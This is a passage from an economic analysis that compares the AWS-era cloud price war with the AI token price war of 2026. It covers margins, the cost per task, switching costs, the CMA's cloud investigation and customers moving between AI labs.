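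AWS's revenue then fell from the first quarter to the second for the first time, although customers used almost 90% more of its services than a year earlier. If usage grew at a steady rate, it rose by about 17% during the quarter. Revenue fell by 4%, so the average price per unit of usage fell by roughly 18%. The headline cuts were much larger because they covered only some services.

Outsiders could only guess how the price cuts had affected profits until 23 April 2015, when Amazon first published separate results for AWS. Those figures exclude the cost of paying staff in shares.

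| Quarter | AWS revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2014 | $1,050 million | $245 million | 23% |
| Q2 2014 | $1,005 million | $77 million | 8% |
| Q3 2014 | $1,169 million | $98 million | 8% |
| Q4 2014 | $1,420 million | $240 million | 17% |
| Q1 2015 | $1,566 million | $265 million | 17% |

Many analysts had assumed that AWS made little or no money, so the profits surprised them. But the table also shows that the price war cut operating profit by more than two-thirds in one quarter, because AWS took in less money while running more machines. AWS needed a year to get back to its old profit, and by then it was selling 49% more.

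### What got cheaper and what didn't

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2018), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, built price indexes for AWS covering 2009 to 2016. They adjusted for quality, so a faster machine at the same price counts as a price cut. Prices fell by about 7% a year for rented machines, 11% for managed databases and 17% for storage. From the start of 2014 they fell faster, by roughly 10%, 22% and 25% a year. The timing suggests that competition was responsible, since Google and Microsoft began to challenge AWS on price then.

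Darrow (2016), in *The Era of Cloud Price Discounts Is Fading*, wrote that networking, workflow tools and data analytics had not become cheaper along with machines and storage, and called the price of moving data out of a cloud "downright breathtaking". The fall in database prices is evidence against the claim that only interchangeable services got cheaper, because an application built around one provider's managed database is hard to move.

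Price cuts had slowed by 2016. AWS had made about 52 since 2006, but only two in the first eight and a half months of 2016 (Darrow, 2016, *Why Cloud Vendors Aren't Talking So Much About Price Cuts Anymore*). In 2014, Scott Guthrie, who ran Azure, was asked whether the three companies would keep cutting prices indefinitely, and he replied, "That's the way I'm modeling it." In September 2016 he said, "For the most part we're not competing on price."

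Lydia Leong of the research firm Gartner noticed that the providers were adding features to existing products for free instead of making large price cuts. Azure still used promotional prices to attract customers, who could face steep increases when the offers ended. Deutsche Bank's analysts expected margins to improve because the providers' costs were still falling. They were right about AWS, which had an operating margin of 25% in 2016, even after counting stock-based pay as an expense.

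### The falling price of tokens

AI prices have fallen much faster than cloud prices. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The price of a million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 95% a year, compared with 7% a year for AWS's rented machines. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. These figures probably overstate the gain for customers, since developers can tune a small, cheap model to do well on a familiar test.

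Some of the decline came from new models and some from cuts to the prices of existing ones. Brown and Atelsek (2025), in *Hyperscaler GenAI gets cheaper as pricing finds its level*, counted 187 price cuts in 2024 on Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, averaging 39%. Google cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash by more than 80% in August 2024 and cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro by 67–75% that October. The cloud providers gave these cuts little publicity, and Brown and Atelsek took the cuts as a sign of disappointing demand.

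Demand was no longer disappointing in 2026, but prices kept falling. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* that in June OpenAI was considering making steep cuts before Anthropic could make its own. At the end of June, Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a temporary discount of one-third. Within about ten days, xAI, OpenAI and Meta had released new models at new prices.

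The next round of price cuts came on 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 cost around 40% less to run than the model it replaced. OpenAI priced two cheaper versions of GPT-6 at half the promotional price of their predecessor. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies attributed the cuts to greater efficiency. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Fortune that the labs were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit from AI.

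By October, OpenAI was also charging business customers 20–30% less than its published price, and some even less, according to 김 (2026), in *최대 40% 할인 제안"···오픈AI 파격 공세에 앤트로픽 고객 뺏기나*. One target was Rippling, which makes personnel software. In May, Anthropic supplied 57% of the models that Rippling's engineers used for coding and OpenAI 16%, but Rippling has since been moving work to OpenAI to save money. CodeRabbit, which reviews software code and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought mostly from Anthropic in the spring of 2026. By October it bought mostly from OpenAI, Parekh reports.

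### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

Businesses complained about rising AI bills throughout these cuts, partly because they were using AI for more tasks. Bills also rose because newer models often use more tokens on each job, as they reason at length before answering and agents work through many steps.

Suppose the transcription business uses a model that charges $10 per million tokens and needs 12,000 tokens to correct a transcript. Each attempt costs 12 cents. If the customer accepts 60% of attempts and the firm repeats the rest until they pass, an accepted transcript costs 20 cents. A newer model charges half as much per token but uses 40,000 tokens, because it checks its work against the recording and looks up names. Each attempt now costs 20 cents. If the customer accepts 90% of attempts, an accepted transcript costs about 22 cents, which is 11% more than before even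 though the price per token has halved.

The firm may still prefer the newer model. If each rejected attempt takes $1 of an editor's time, the newer model cuts the full cost of an accepted transcript from 87 cents to 33 cents. Customers who pay extra for the best models may be making this calculation, since a rejected piece of work usually costs far more than the tokens that produced it.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised the new GPT-6 models as "half the price per token, and even less per task", apparently with both measures in mind. The price per task can fall further than the price per token if a model uses fewer tokens or fails less often. Customers can confirm that saving only on their own work, because it depends on what they count as a finished task.

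### When a price cut pays

Suppose a lab sells 100 billion tokens a month at $10 per million, and serving them costs $4 per million. It takes in $1 million and makes a gross profit of $600,000. Then it halves its price. The table shows how many tokens it must sell to get back to the old revenue and the old gross profit.

| Serving cost after the cut, per million tokens | Gross profit per million tokens | Sales needed to match old revenue | Sales needed to match old gross profit |
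|---|---|---|---|
| $4 (unchanged) | $1 | 200 billion | 600 billion |
| $2 | $3 | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| $1 | $4 | 200 billion | 150 billion |

If a company with a 60% gross margin halves its price and sells three times as many units at the same cost per unit, its revenue rises by half but its gross profit falls by half. At AWS, revenue fell by 4% from the previous quarter in the second quarter of 2014, while operating profit fell by 69%.

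The second row compares the lab with its own past, so it seems to support a lab that says it is passing its savings on to customers. The saving lets the lab afford the price cut, but doesn't by itself make the cut more profitable than keeping the old price. If the lab had halved its serving cost and kept the old price, it would have made $800,000 on the same sales. To do better than that at the lower price, it must sell 267 billion tokens.

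Suppose a rival has already cut its price, and half the lab's customers would leave if it kept charging $10. The lab would then earn only $400,000 at that price, and could match that by selling about 133 billion tokens at $5. So a cut can be the best choice for each lab even though all of them would earn more if none had cut. The OpenRouter study found that demand responded little to price. If that is true of the whole market, most of the extra sales from a price cut must come from rivals, who are likely to respond with cuts of their own.

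### Whether investors are paying for the cuts

A popular view is that AWS paid for its price cuts with efficiency savings, while AI labs pay for theirs with investors' money. *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, a July 2026 opinion piece on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, makes this argument. According to the piece, AWS was profitable at the time of every cut, and its savings came from hardware such as its own Graviton processors and the Nitro system, which moves background work off the main processor.

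Amazon introduced Nitro in 2017 and the first Graviton in 2018, after the price war had slowed, so they cannot explain the cuts of 2014. AWS did become more efficient in those years, as its quick recovery suggests. But its costs did not halve in the days after Google's announcement, so at first it paid for the cuts by accepting a margin of 8% instead of 23%. It stayed profitable throughout 2014, though the results Amazon published in 2015 do not cover AWS's early years.

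The flywheel story also leaves out Google, which started the 2014 round of price cuts. Google Cloud lost $5.6 billion in 2020 on revenue of $13.1 billion and made its first quarterly profit only in 2023. Profits from search advertising covered the losses, so at least Google's side of the cloud price war was subsidised too, by a parent company rather than by outside investors.

The claim that AI labs sell below cost was accurate until recently. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that OpenAI once had a negative gross margin on GPT-4. OpenAI was then charging customers less than the computing power cost, and investors made up the difference.

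Anthropic can now pay for its own price cuts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, or 10% of revenue. Like AWS's early figures, this figure excludes pay in shares. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

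Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin vary widely. Before the company published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% for the second quarter. This now looks too low. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and its entire compute bill, including training, was $5.6 billion, so the margin would be 52% even if all of that compute counted as a cost of serving customers. Dylan Patel says a typical lab uses about 40% of its compute to serve customers. If Anthropic did the same, serving cost about $2.2 billion and the gross margin was about 81%.

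Other reports give similar figures for Anthropic's margin. Parekh cites one report of around 75% on existing models and another of more than 80% before Anthropic pays its partners. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a higher figure. Anthropic's margin appears large enough to absorb a 40% price cut even if its costs don't fall. At a gross margin of 80%, serving costs are 20% of the old price and would be one-third of the price after the cut.

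OpenAI's losses are far larger than any AWS reported. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. These losses exclude a further $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

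But OpenAI's loss includes the cost of research and training, for which AWS had no close equivalent. As Amodei's example showed, a lab can sell every token for more than it costs to serve and still lose billions on its next model. The Information also reported that OpenAI had found a way to halve the cost of inference, and had kept it secret from most of its staff in case other labs copied it. If that saving covered the models whose prices OpenAI halved, its gross margin on them would not have changed.

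Even so, investors bear part of the cost. OpenAI could have kept the savings and lost less money. Instead it passed them on to customers, risking investors' money in the hope that new customers will bring in more than it gave up. Its revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, but its losses still rose, so the price cuts had not paid for themselves by then. Higher research spending could have hidden some of the benefit.

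How long a company can sustain a price war depends partly on where its subsidy comes from. Google could subsidize its cloud business with search profits, which came in every quarter whether or not that business did well. OpenAI has to raise more money from investors, who are more likely to refuse if the price war goes badly.

### Scarce computing power

Dylan Patel thinks the labs' margins will remain high because computing power is scarce. He says a megawatt of data-centre capacity usually rents for $10 million to $15 million a year, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. At a rent of $13 million, that is a gross margin of 74%. Even a newcomer can make money at these rents by hosting an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi. If so, hosts of open-weight models, which should face the fiercest price competition, are still charging more than their costs.

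The two leading labs can therefore outbid almost everyone else for machines. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will take about 30% of the computing power added in 2026 and 40–50% of that added in 2027. Their rivals would then have less capacity to undercut them, as in the Cournot model.

But scarcity also lets the owners of machines charge more. SpaceX has rented capacity to other AI companies for $25 million to $40 million a megawatt. If a lab earned $50 million from each megawatt, its gross margin would fall to 50% at the lower rent and 20% at the higher one. Anthropic has already faced some of these higher costs, through the expensive short-term capacity that Sacra reports for the third quarter.

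Dylan Patel expects most computing power to still rent for less than $20 million a megawatt at the end of 2027. A company usually needs a signed customer before it can borrow the money to build a data centre, which gives the customer some bargaining power. SpaceX could charge more because it had built its data centres first. The lab's gross margin would still be 60% at $20 million a megawatt. Patel also warns that the labs' revenue per megawatt could stall if safety concerns or regulation kept them from releasing their best models, because competitors would catch up with the models on sale.

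OpenAI may have more capacity to fill than Anthropic, which could help explain a price war at a time when labs are short of machines. Dylan Patel estimates that both companies began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and will end it with more than 5 each, but in the third quarter OpenAI earned only about 60% as much revenue as Anthropic. Part of the difference is that OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. Efficiency gains also free up machines, so a lab that halves the computing power needed for each token has twice as many tokens to sell.

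Anthropic has behaved more like a company that is short of machines. Its large customers get about 15% off for promising to spend a minimum amount, but the discount ends when they reach the usage limit in their contract. They then pay about 18% more for each additional token unless they negotiate a new deal. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically let cloud customers keep the discount on spending above the promised amount. OpenAI gives its customers until the end of the following month to negotiate.

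### How much of the cloud pattern has returned

The market leader acted differently in the two price wars. In 2014 Google cut its cloud prices first, and AWS, the leader, followed within days. In 2026 Anthropic, which led in AI sales to businesses, discounted Sonnet 5 before its rivals released their new models that summer. In September it and OpenAI cut prices within hours of each other. AWS had to cut the price of machines that customers were already renting, and its profit fell at once. The AI labs have made many of their cuts by releasing new models that are cheaper to run, which protects more of their margin. Cloud providers could not do this as often because they did not replace their main product every few months.

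In AI, as in cloud, prices have fallen most for what customers can easily buy elsewhere. Brown and Atelsek found no price cuts in 2024 for Microsoft's Copilot assistants on its cloud price list, while the models underneath them became much cheaper. Parekh reports that Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programmers and office staff, have become more expensive. But competition can lower the prices of finished products too. OpenAI has been discounting its coding tool, Codex, or giving it away to win customers from Anthropic.

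AI price cuts have not yet slowed as cloud price cuts did. By 2016 Amazon and Microsoft could win business with services their rivals lacked, so they had less need to cut the price of machines. The AI labs hope agents will give them the same advantage. For now, a customer such as CodeRabbit can move most of its spending from one lab to another within six months, and each new release gives it another reason to compare prices.

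## Switching costs and lock-in

CodeRabbit moved most of its AI spending from one lab to another within six months. Cloud customers rarely make such a switch. In Britain, fewer than 1% of them change provider in a year, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition regulator. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition in the market was not working well, partly because customers find it hard to leave. If AI customers stay as mobile as CodeRabbit, the labs cannot protect their margins the way cloud providers did. But AI customers may be mobile only because they have had little time to settle on one lab, in which case prices could rise later.

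### What keeps a cloud customer in place

Egress fees are the most visible obstacle to switching. At S3's original prices, transferring a gigabyte out cost as much as storing it for 40 days. Records of what customers pay understate the deterrent, since customers who stay to avoid the fees never pay them. The CMA's *Appendix M* therefore estimates what each customer would owe at list prices for moving all its data out once. On average, the fee was at most 10% of annual cloud spending if paid in one year, or at most 5% a year if spread over three years, the usual length of a contract.

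Technical work is usually a bigger obstacle to switching than egress fees. A customer may have to rewrite applications built on managed services, and engineers who know AWS well have to learn Azure's tools. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, one customer reports that egress fees never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill and that the main burden of switching was time and effort. The fees matter more to a customer that uses two clouds at once, because it pays them repeatedly. Another customer put its egress costs from running several clouds at ten times what it would pay to leave.

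Committed-spend contracts discourage customers from switching providers, but only until the contract ends. Suppose a business promises a provider $1 million a year for three years in return for a discount. If it moves a fifth of its work to a rival in the second year, it still owes the full $1 million, so even a rival that charged half as much would add to its costs. The CMA found that rivals could profitably compete against such contracts, and that the contracts in their current form did not harm competition.

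Microsoft's software licences keep customers on its cloud by making rival clouds more expensive. Many businesses run Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server on rented machines. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. A business that already owns a licence for certain Microsoft products usually cannot use it on AWS or Google Cloud.

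### How the CMA measured switching

Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023. Its *Cloud services market study final report* warned that barriers to switching could let the market leaders avoid competing vigorously. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for machines, storage and other basic infrastructure in 2024, while Google had 5–10%. AWS and Microsoft had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

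To count switchers, the CMA obtained customer lists from AWS, Microsoft and Google that showed each customer's yearly spending. According to the CMA's *Appendix H*, its staff picked out customers whose spending with one provider had fallen by 85% in a year, then looked for the same names on the other two lists. They counted a customer as a switcher only if its spending elsewhere had risen by at least 60% of the fall. For example, a customer that spent $10,000 less with Microsoft had to spend at least $6,000 more with AWS or Google.

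Very few cloud customers switched providers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found 41 switchers among 36,310 customers in 2020, 38 among 42,325 in 2021 and 41 among 47,031 in 2022, or about one in a thousand each year. Most of the switchers were small, but the 41 in 2022 moved $9.1 million in total. That is an average of about $221,000 each, compared with an average bill of about $152,000 across all customers, so one or a few large customers must account for most of the total.

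The true rate is probably higher. The method misses customers that moved over several years, went to smaller providers such as Oracle, or appeared under different names on different lists. Even if it missed nine switchers for every one it found, only 1% of customers would have switched in a year.

A low switching rate does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers stay too. Some large customers told the CMA they had never considered leaving because their provider met their needs. The case for lock-in is stronger because the two leading providers also earned unusually high returns, which should have attracted rivals offering lower prices.

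### What the providers said in reply

AWS and Microsoft cited surveys showing that many businesses use several clouds. The CMA's *Appendix I* confirms this for the largest customers. Only 7.5% of customers used at least two of the three main clouds in 2023, but those customers accounted for 41% of spending. About 2% of customers with bills under $10,000 used more than one, compared with 50–60% of those spending over $20 million. A typical customer with two clouds spent about 80% of its cloud budget on one of them.

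One provider, whose name the CMA withheld, argued that most of the tenders it entered came from its existing customers. It said their willingness to invite rival bids showed that they did not feel tied to one supplier. The CMA gave this argument little weight because most customers buy cloud services without a tender. Customers that feel locked in may be the least likely to hold a tender.

The firms also disputed the estimates of egress fees. Microsoft said that customers often negotiate discounts and that an average weighted by spending would be lower. The CMA agreed that weighting would lower the average, but kept an unweighted one because it wanted to know what customers of different sizes faced, and the smallest paid proportionately more. AWS said that customers who switch do not always move all their data. The CMA answered that AWS's own free transfer programme for departing customers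 required them to leave nothing behind and finish within 60 days.

### Voluntary commitments in Britain and a law in the EU

The CMA's investigators recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. On 25 March 2026 the board chose voluntary commitments instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out what the two companies promised.

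Customers in Britain who leave Microsoft or AWS will have at least 180 days to move their data for free, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. This also applies to customers who move just one service. Customers who use several clouds will pay no more than the provider's own cost to transfer data between them. Both companies also promised direct links between their data centres and those of rivals, and a process for requesting technical changes that would help their services work with rivals' services.

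The board said this approach would bring results faster and that it could return to formal powers if necessary. But the nonprofit The Balanced Economy argued that such commitments tend to be "overly general and difficult to enforce" (quoted in Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon and took no part in the decision.

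The first review partly supported the critics. According to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026), the CMA found in October that AWS and Microsoft had cut their switching fees but still had more to do. *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November the CMA began asking software developers how easily they could move between clouds.

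The CMA opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software because the company had made no material progress on licensing. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (October 2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The final decision is due in 2027.

The European Union chose to legislate. Its Data Act has limited switching charges since January 2024 to costs directly linked to the switch, and it bans them from 12 January 2027. The CMA's *Appendix N* records that Google, AWS and Microsoft all began offering free transfers to departing customers worldwide within about two months of the first limit. Providers may still charge customers in the EU for regular transfers between two clouds, but only at cost. The Act also forbids technical and contractual obstacles to switching, but Kirkwood points out that it does not cover the wide range of connected products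 that each provider sells with its cloud.

These measures mostly address the smaller obstacle to switching. If egress fees are a few per cent of a customer's annual bill and rewriting software costs far more, few customers will leave because transfers are free. Free transfers may be more useful to customers who already want to use two clouds.

### Low prices first, higher prices later

Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) and Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro's *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988) explain how suppliers set prices when customers find it costly to leave. The main idea is that suppliers offer bargains to win customers and charge more once they have them.

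Suppose it costs any supplier $10,000 a year to serve the transcription business, and changing supplier would cost the business $3,000. In the second year, its supplier can charge up to $13,000 before the business leaves. Suppliers know this at the start, so they compete by offering the first year for as little as $7,000. The business pays $20,000 over two years, the same as if switching were free.

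Lock-in therefore does not necessarily raise the total bill, but it does if only one supplier bids at the start or if the customer does not realise how hard leaving will be. While a market is growing quickly, a supplier that charges everyone the same price has reason to keep it low, because most of the business is still to be won. When growth slows, the supplier has more to gain from raising the price its existing customers pay.

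Farrell and Shapiro concluded that a supplier with many captive customers may prefer to keep charging them a high price and leave new customers to a rival. Switching costs can then help a rival enter the market, even though they protect the supplier's existing sales.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its economic model, a lab sells to a business that builds an application, and a rival lab arrives later. The business learns how to get good results from the first lab's model by using it. If it learns little, the lab charges a high fee at once and accepts that the business will leave. If it learns a lot, the lab charges a low fee at first, so that the business uses the model heavily and becomes reluctant to start again with another. But the lab finds it harder to keep the business if what the business has learned also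 works on the rival's model. How much of their experience customers can reuse with a rival therefore matters at least as much as any fee for leaving.

### How much cheaper a rival has to be

Suppose a business pays $100,000 a month for a service, and a rival offers the same service for 20% less. Switching would save $20,000 a month, so the business would recover a migration cost of $500,000 in 25 months, or one of $50,000 in two and a half months.

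The decision also depends on how long the business expects the saving to last. The table shows the smallest discount that would cover the cost of moving.

| Expected life of the saving | Discount needed if moving costs $500,000 | Discount needed if moving costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | No discount is enough | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 42% | 4.2% |
| 36 months | 14% | 1.4% |

For a customer spending $100,000 a month, a 20% discount covers the cost of a $500,000 migration only if it lasts at least 25 months, but it more than covers a $50,000 migration even if it lasts only four. Frequent price cuts and new models therefore give customers with low migration costs more chances to gain by switching. They discourage customers with high migration costs from switching, because today's best offer may not last long enough to recover the expense.

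The current supplier doesn't have to match the rival's price. Over three years, it could keep the customer with the expensive migration by cutting its price by about 6%, to just under $94,000 a month. It would have to cut the price by nearly 19% to keep the other customer.

In this example, free data transfers might make little difference. If egress fees were 5% of a year's bill, or $60,000 of the $500,000, abolishing them would shorten the wait from 25 months to 22.

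### Which parts of an AI service are hard to leave

For a business that uses a model only through an API, switching costs are close to those in the $50,000 case, or well below them. If the transcription business wanted a different model to correct its transcripts, its programmer would change a few lines of code and check a sample of the results. The new model might spell names differently or ignore part of an instruction, so the firm might have to reword its prompts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the example of the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

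An agent is harder to replace because it depends on more than the model. The agent that fetches the firm's recordings and sends its invoices needs passwords and permissions for each system it uses. It may also have built up a record of which clients want summaries and which guests don't want their middle names used. Taboga lists several such switching costs, including chat histories that are hard to move between suppliers and coding tools that companies have built into how they test and release software. Many customers also have to approve a new supplier. A bank needs to know where its data will go and whom it can hold liable, even if the new model is cheaper.

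Common standards reduce some switching costs. The Model Context Protocol, for example, gives agents a shared way to connect to other programs, so a firm does not have to rebuild every connection for a new model. The firm still has to set up the permissions again, and the protocol does not transfer what the old agent learned. AWS and Microsoft support the protocol, and the CMA thinks such standards may in time make it easier to move between clouds.

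AI could also weaken older kinds of lock-in. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work needed to switch clouds, at least to some degree. If agents could rewrite an application for a tenth of the usual cost, the $500,000 migration in the example would become the $50,000 one. A customer could also use one lab's agents to help it switch to another lab.

Lock-in to AI may also come from software that a business already uses. Microsoft is adding assistants and agents to its office programs, and the CMA gave this as a reason for opening its investigation in 2026 instead of waiting. The CMA wants rivals' AI tools to be able to work with those programs. If they cannot, a customer who is free in theory to change models could still use Microsoft's assistant because no other assistant can open the customer's files properly.

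### What OpenRouter's figures reveal

Switching between labs' models is about as easy as it can be on OpenRouter. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied its traffic from May to September 2025. As Taboga summarises their results, closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of closed models' performance. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving more work to open models could save the world's AI customers about $25 billion a year.

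Taboga treats the premium partly as evidence of switching costs, but it is weak evidence because OpenRouter removes most of those costs. OpenRouter's customers may have paid eight times as much because the last 10% of performance mattered to them, or because they distrusted the alternatives. That would be a preference for a better product, and it could disappear quickly if open models improved.

Something did change in 2026. Taboga estimates weekly traffic on OpenRouter, and counts the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together.

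| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Four US labs' closed models, trillion tokens | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell by almost two-thirds in six months, even though their traffic nearly tripled, because traffic to all other models grew more than fifteenfold. These figures could mean that many customers left the four labs, or that none left and most new work went elsewhere. Fradkin's earlier study found both patterns on OpenRouter, which suggests that departures and new work both contributed to the shift.

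The labs also lost a smaller share of spending than of tokens. If the average prices from 2025 still applied, and every model outside the four labs sold at the open-model price, the labs' 23% of tokens would bring in about 71% of spending.

OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch, so neither the high share nor the fall is a good guide to the rest of the market. These developers' switching costs are close to zero, so other businesses are unlikely to switch more freely than they do.

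### The customers who left Anthropic

Larger customers with direct contracts provide a better test. Parekh summarises a report by The Information on several such customers that moved work from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026. At Rippling, Anthropic's share of engineers' coding work had dropped from 57% to 18% by late October, and OpenAI's had reached 52%.

Replit, which sells a popular AI coding application, moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI after OpenAI offered it more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. The switch took hours of programming, and moving Replit's products took a few days, less time than Replit had spent negotiating its previous contract with Anthropic. If Replit would otherwise have paid $100 million a year, a 30% discount saved it about $82,000 a day, so the switch probably paid for itself within weeks.

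AI labs have copied committed-spend contracts from the cloud business. Such a contract can hold a customer until it expires, but a demand for a larger commitment at renewal gives the customer a reason to seek rival bids. Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would not renew an earlier discount unless Replit promised to spend more. Replit received a bid from a rival lab and could act on it because its software worked with both labs' models.

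These cases show that lock-in to a model is weak, even for customers who spend heavily. They are weaker evidence of how many customers will move, because The Information named companies that had moved or received large discounts, and there is no count of similar companies that stayed. Replit resells AI to its own users and earns the difference between what they pay and what it pays the labs. Parekh considers such resellers the most price-sensitive customers in AI.

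The CMA's test might not count even the most striking AI cases as switching. If Rippling's total use stayed the same, its use of Anthropic's models fell by 68%, short of the 85% that the CMA required. Comparing the AI cases directly with the cloud switching rate of one in a thousand is therefore misleading. Some cloud customers may have moved more than half their work without appearing in the CMA's figures.

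Other customers in the report moved less. Atomicwork, which automates technical support, is training new engineers on OpenAI's Codex after receiving free credits. It still expects to spend about $2 million on Claude Code this year and almost $300,000 on Codex. That 87/13 split is close to the usual one among businesses with two clouds, though the annual total includes months before the change. Atomicwork seems to be keeping its established work with its first provider and placing some of its new work with a second, as many cloud customers do.

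A US bank had begun moving some work to Claude when OpenAI doubled the bank's ChatGPT accounts to 500 for the same price, about $40,000 a year. The bank stayed with OpenAI. It had a credible alternative and got a better deal without having to switch.

OpenAI also offered the training company DataCamp 40% off its models if DataCamp used Codex in place of Claude Code. Because the discount depends on adopting a coding agent, it looks more like the first stage of the theory, in which a supplier gives up money now to place a product that customers will find harder to replace. A general price cut could simply reflect competition between similar products. The offer also fits the labs' wider plan to move from selling tokens to selling products.

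### Cloud at the same age

OpenAI's first API is almost six and a half years old. Amazon's cloud business reached that age in September 2012, three months after Microsoft and Google began renting out raw machines. Until they did, a business moving from Amazon's machines to either company would have had to rebuild its applications for a different kind of service. The AI market is younger still if it is dated from March 2023, when OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to businesses. Amazon's cloud business was that age in December 2009, when Azure had no paying customers.

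Nobody has a switching rate for cloud in those years. The CMA's data begin in 2020, when S3 was already 14 years old, so the figure of one in a thousand describes a mature market. Cloud lock-in appears to have grown over time. The CMA's researchers found that egress fees most worried customers who had large amounts of data or had built it up over several years. Customers also started with simple machines and storage, and managed services, which create much of the technical work of leaving, became common only later.

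AI customers' freedom to switch today therefore doesn't prove that they will keep it. But they already have choices that early cloud customers lacked. At least three labs sell models of similar quality, and a business can try another one in an afternoon. Moving a cloud customer's data became more expensive every year, whereas a prompt written for last year's AI model often needs revising for this year's even if the customer stays with the same lab.

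Customers who buy tokens are not locked in, and little in the history of cloud suggests that they will be. The nearest equivalent in cloud is raw machines, which remained the easiest part to leave. It is too early to tell how strongly agents will lock customers in, but Atomicwork's slower change and the condition in DataCamp's offer both suggest that customers and labs already expect agents to be harder to replace than models. The difference will become clearer when businesses that have given an agent a year or two of their records and routines receive an offer like Replit's. If they also need only a few days to move, the labs will have spent money on discounts for customers they cannot keep.

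## Spending ahead of demand in cloud and in AI

AI labs order computing capacity long before they know who will use it, then sell it to customers who can leave almost immediately. Anthropic's contracts for computing power run to 2045, while Replit needed only a few days to move its products from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. Cloud providers also built ahead of demand, but in smaller steps, and the largest challengers had other businesses to cover their losses.

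### How cloud providers paid for growth

AWS opened its first data centres in Virginia in 2006 and added Ireland in 2007, northern California in 2009, Singapore in 2010 and Tokyo in 2011. It could see how quickly customers filled one region before deciding how much to build in the next.

Moderate growth also limited the loss from ordering machines too early. Suppose a provider's machines are all busy and it orders enough new ones for a year's growth, but that growth comes a year late. AWS's revenue rose 49% in the year to the first quarter of 2015. At that rate, a provider with 100 busy machines would order 49 more, and 33% of its 149 machines would be idle for a year. A company that ordered for tenfold growth would have 1,000 machines and work for only 100, so 90% would be idle.

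Google Cloud shows how long a rich parent company could fund a loss-making cloud business. According to Alphabet's annual reports, the unit had an operating loss of $4.3 billion in 2018, $5.6 billion in 2020 and $3.0 billion in 2022. From 2018 to 2022 it lost about $21 billion in total. It made its first quarterly profit, $191 million, in early 2023, fifteen years after Google launched App Engine. Alphabet could afford these losses. Even in 2020, the unit's worst year, Alphabet made an operating profit of $41 billion after absorbing the loss.

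Amazon had less profit to draw on. The whole company made a net loss of $241 million in 2014, while AWS earned $660 million before stock-based compensation. AWS had to fund much of its own spending, which may be why its margin recovered so quickly after the price war.

### What the hyperscalers are spending now

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital expenditure that four large technology companies plan for 2026. Three are the hyperscalers, and the fourth, Meta, builds mainly for its own products.

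| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
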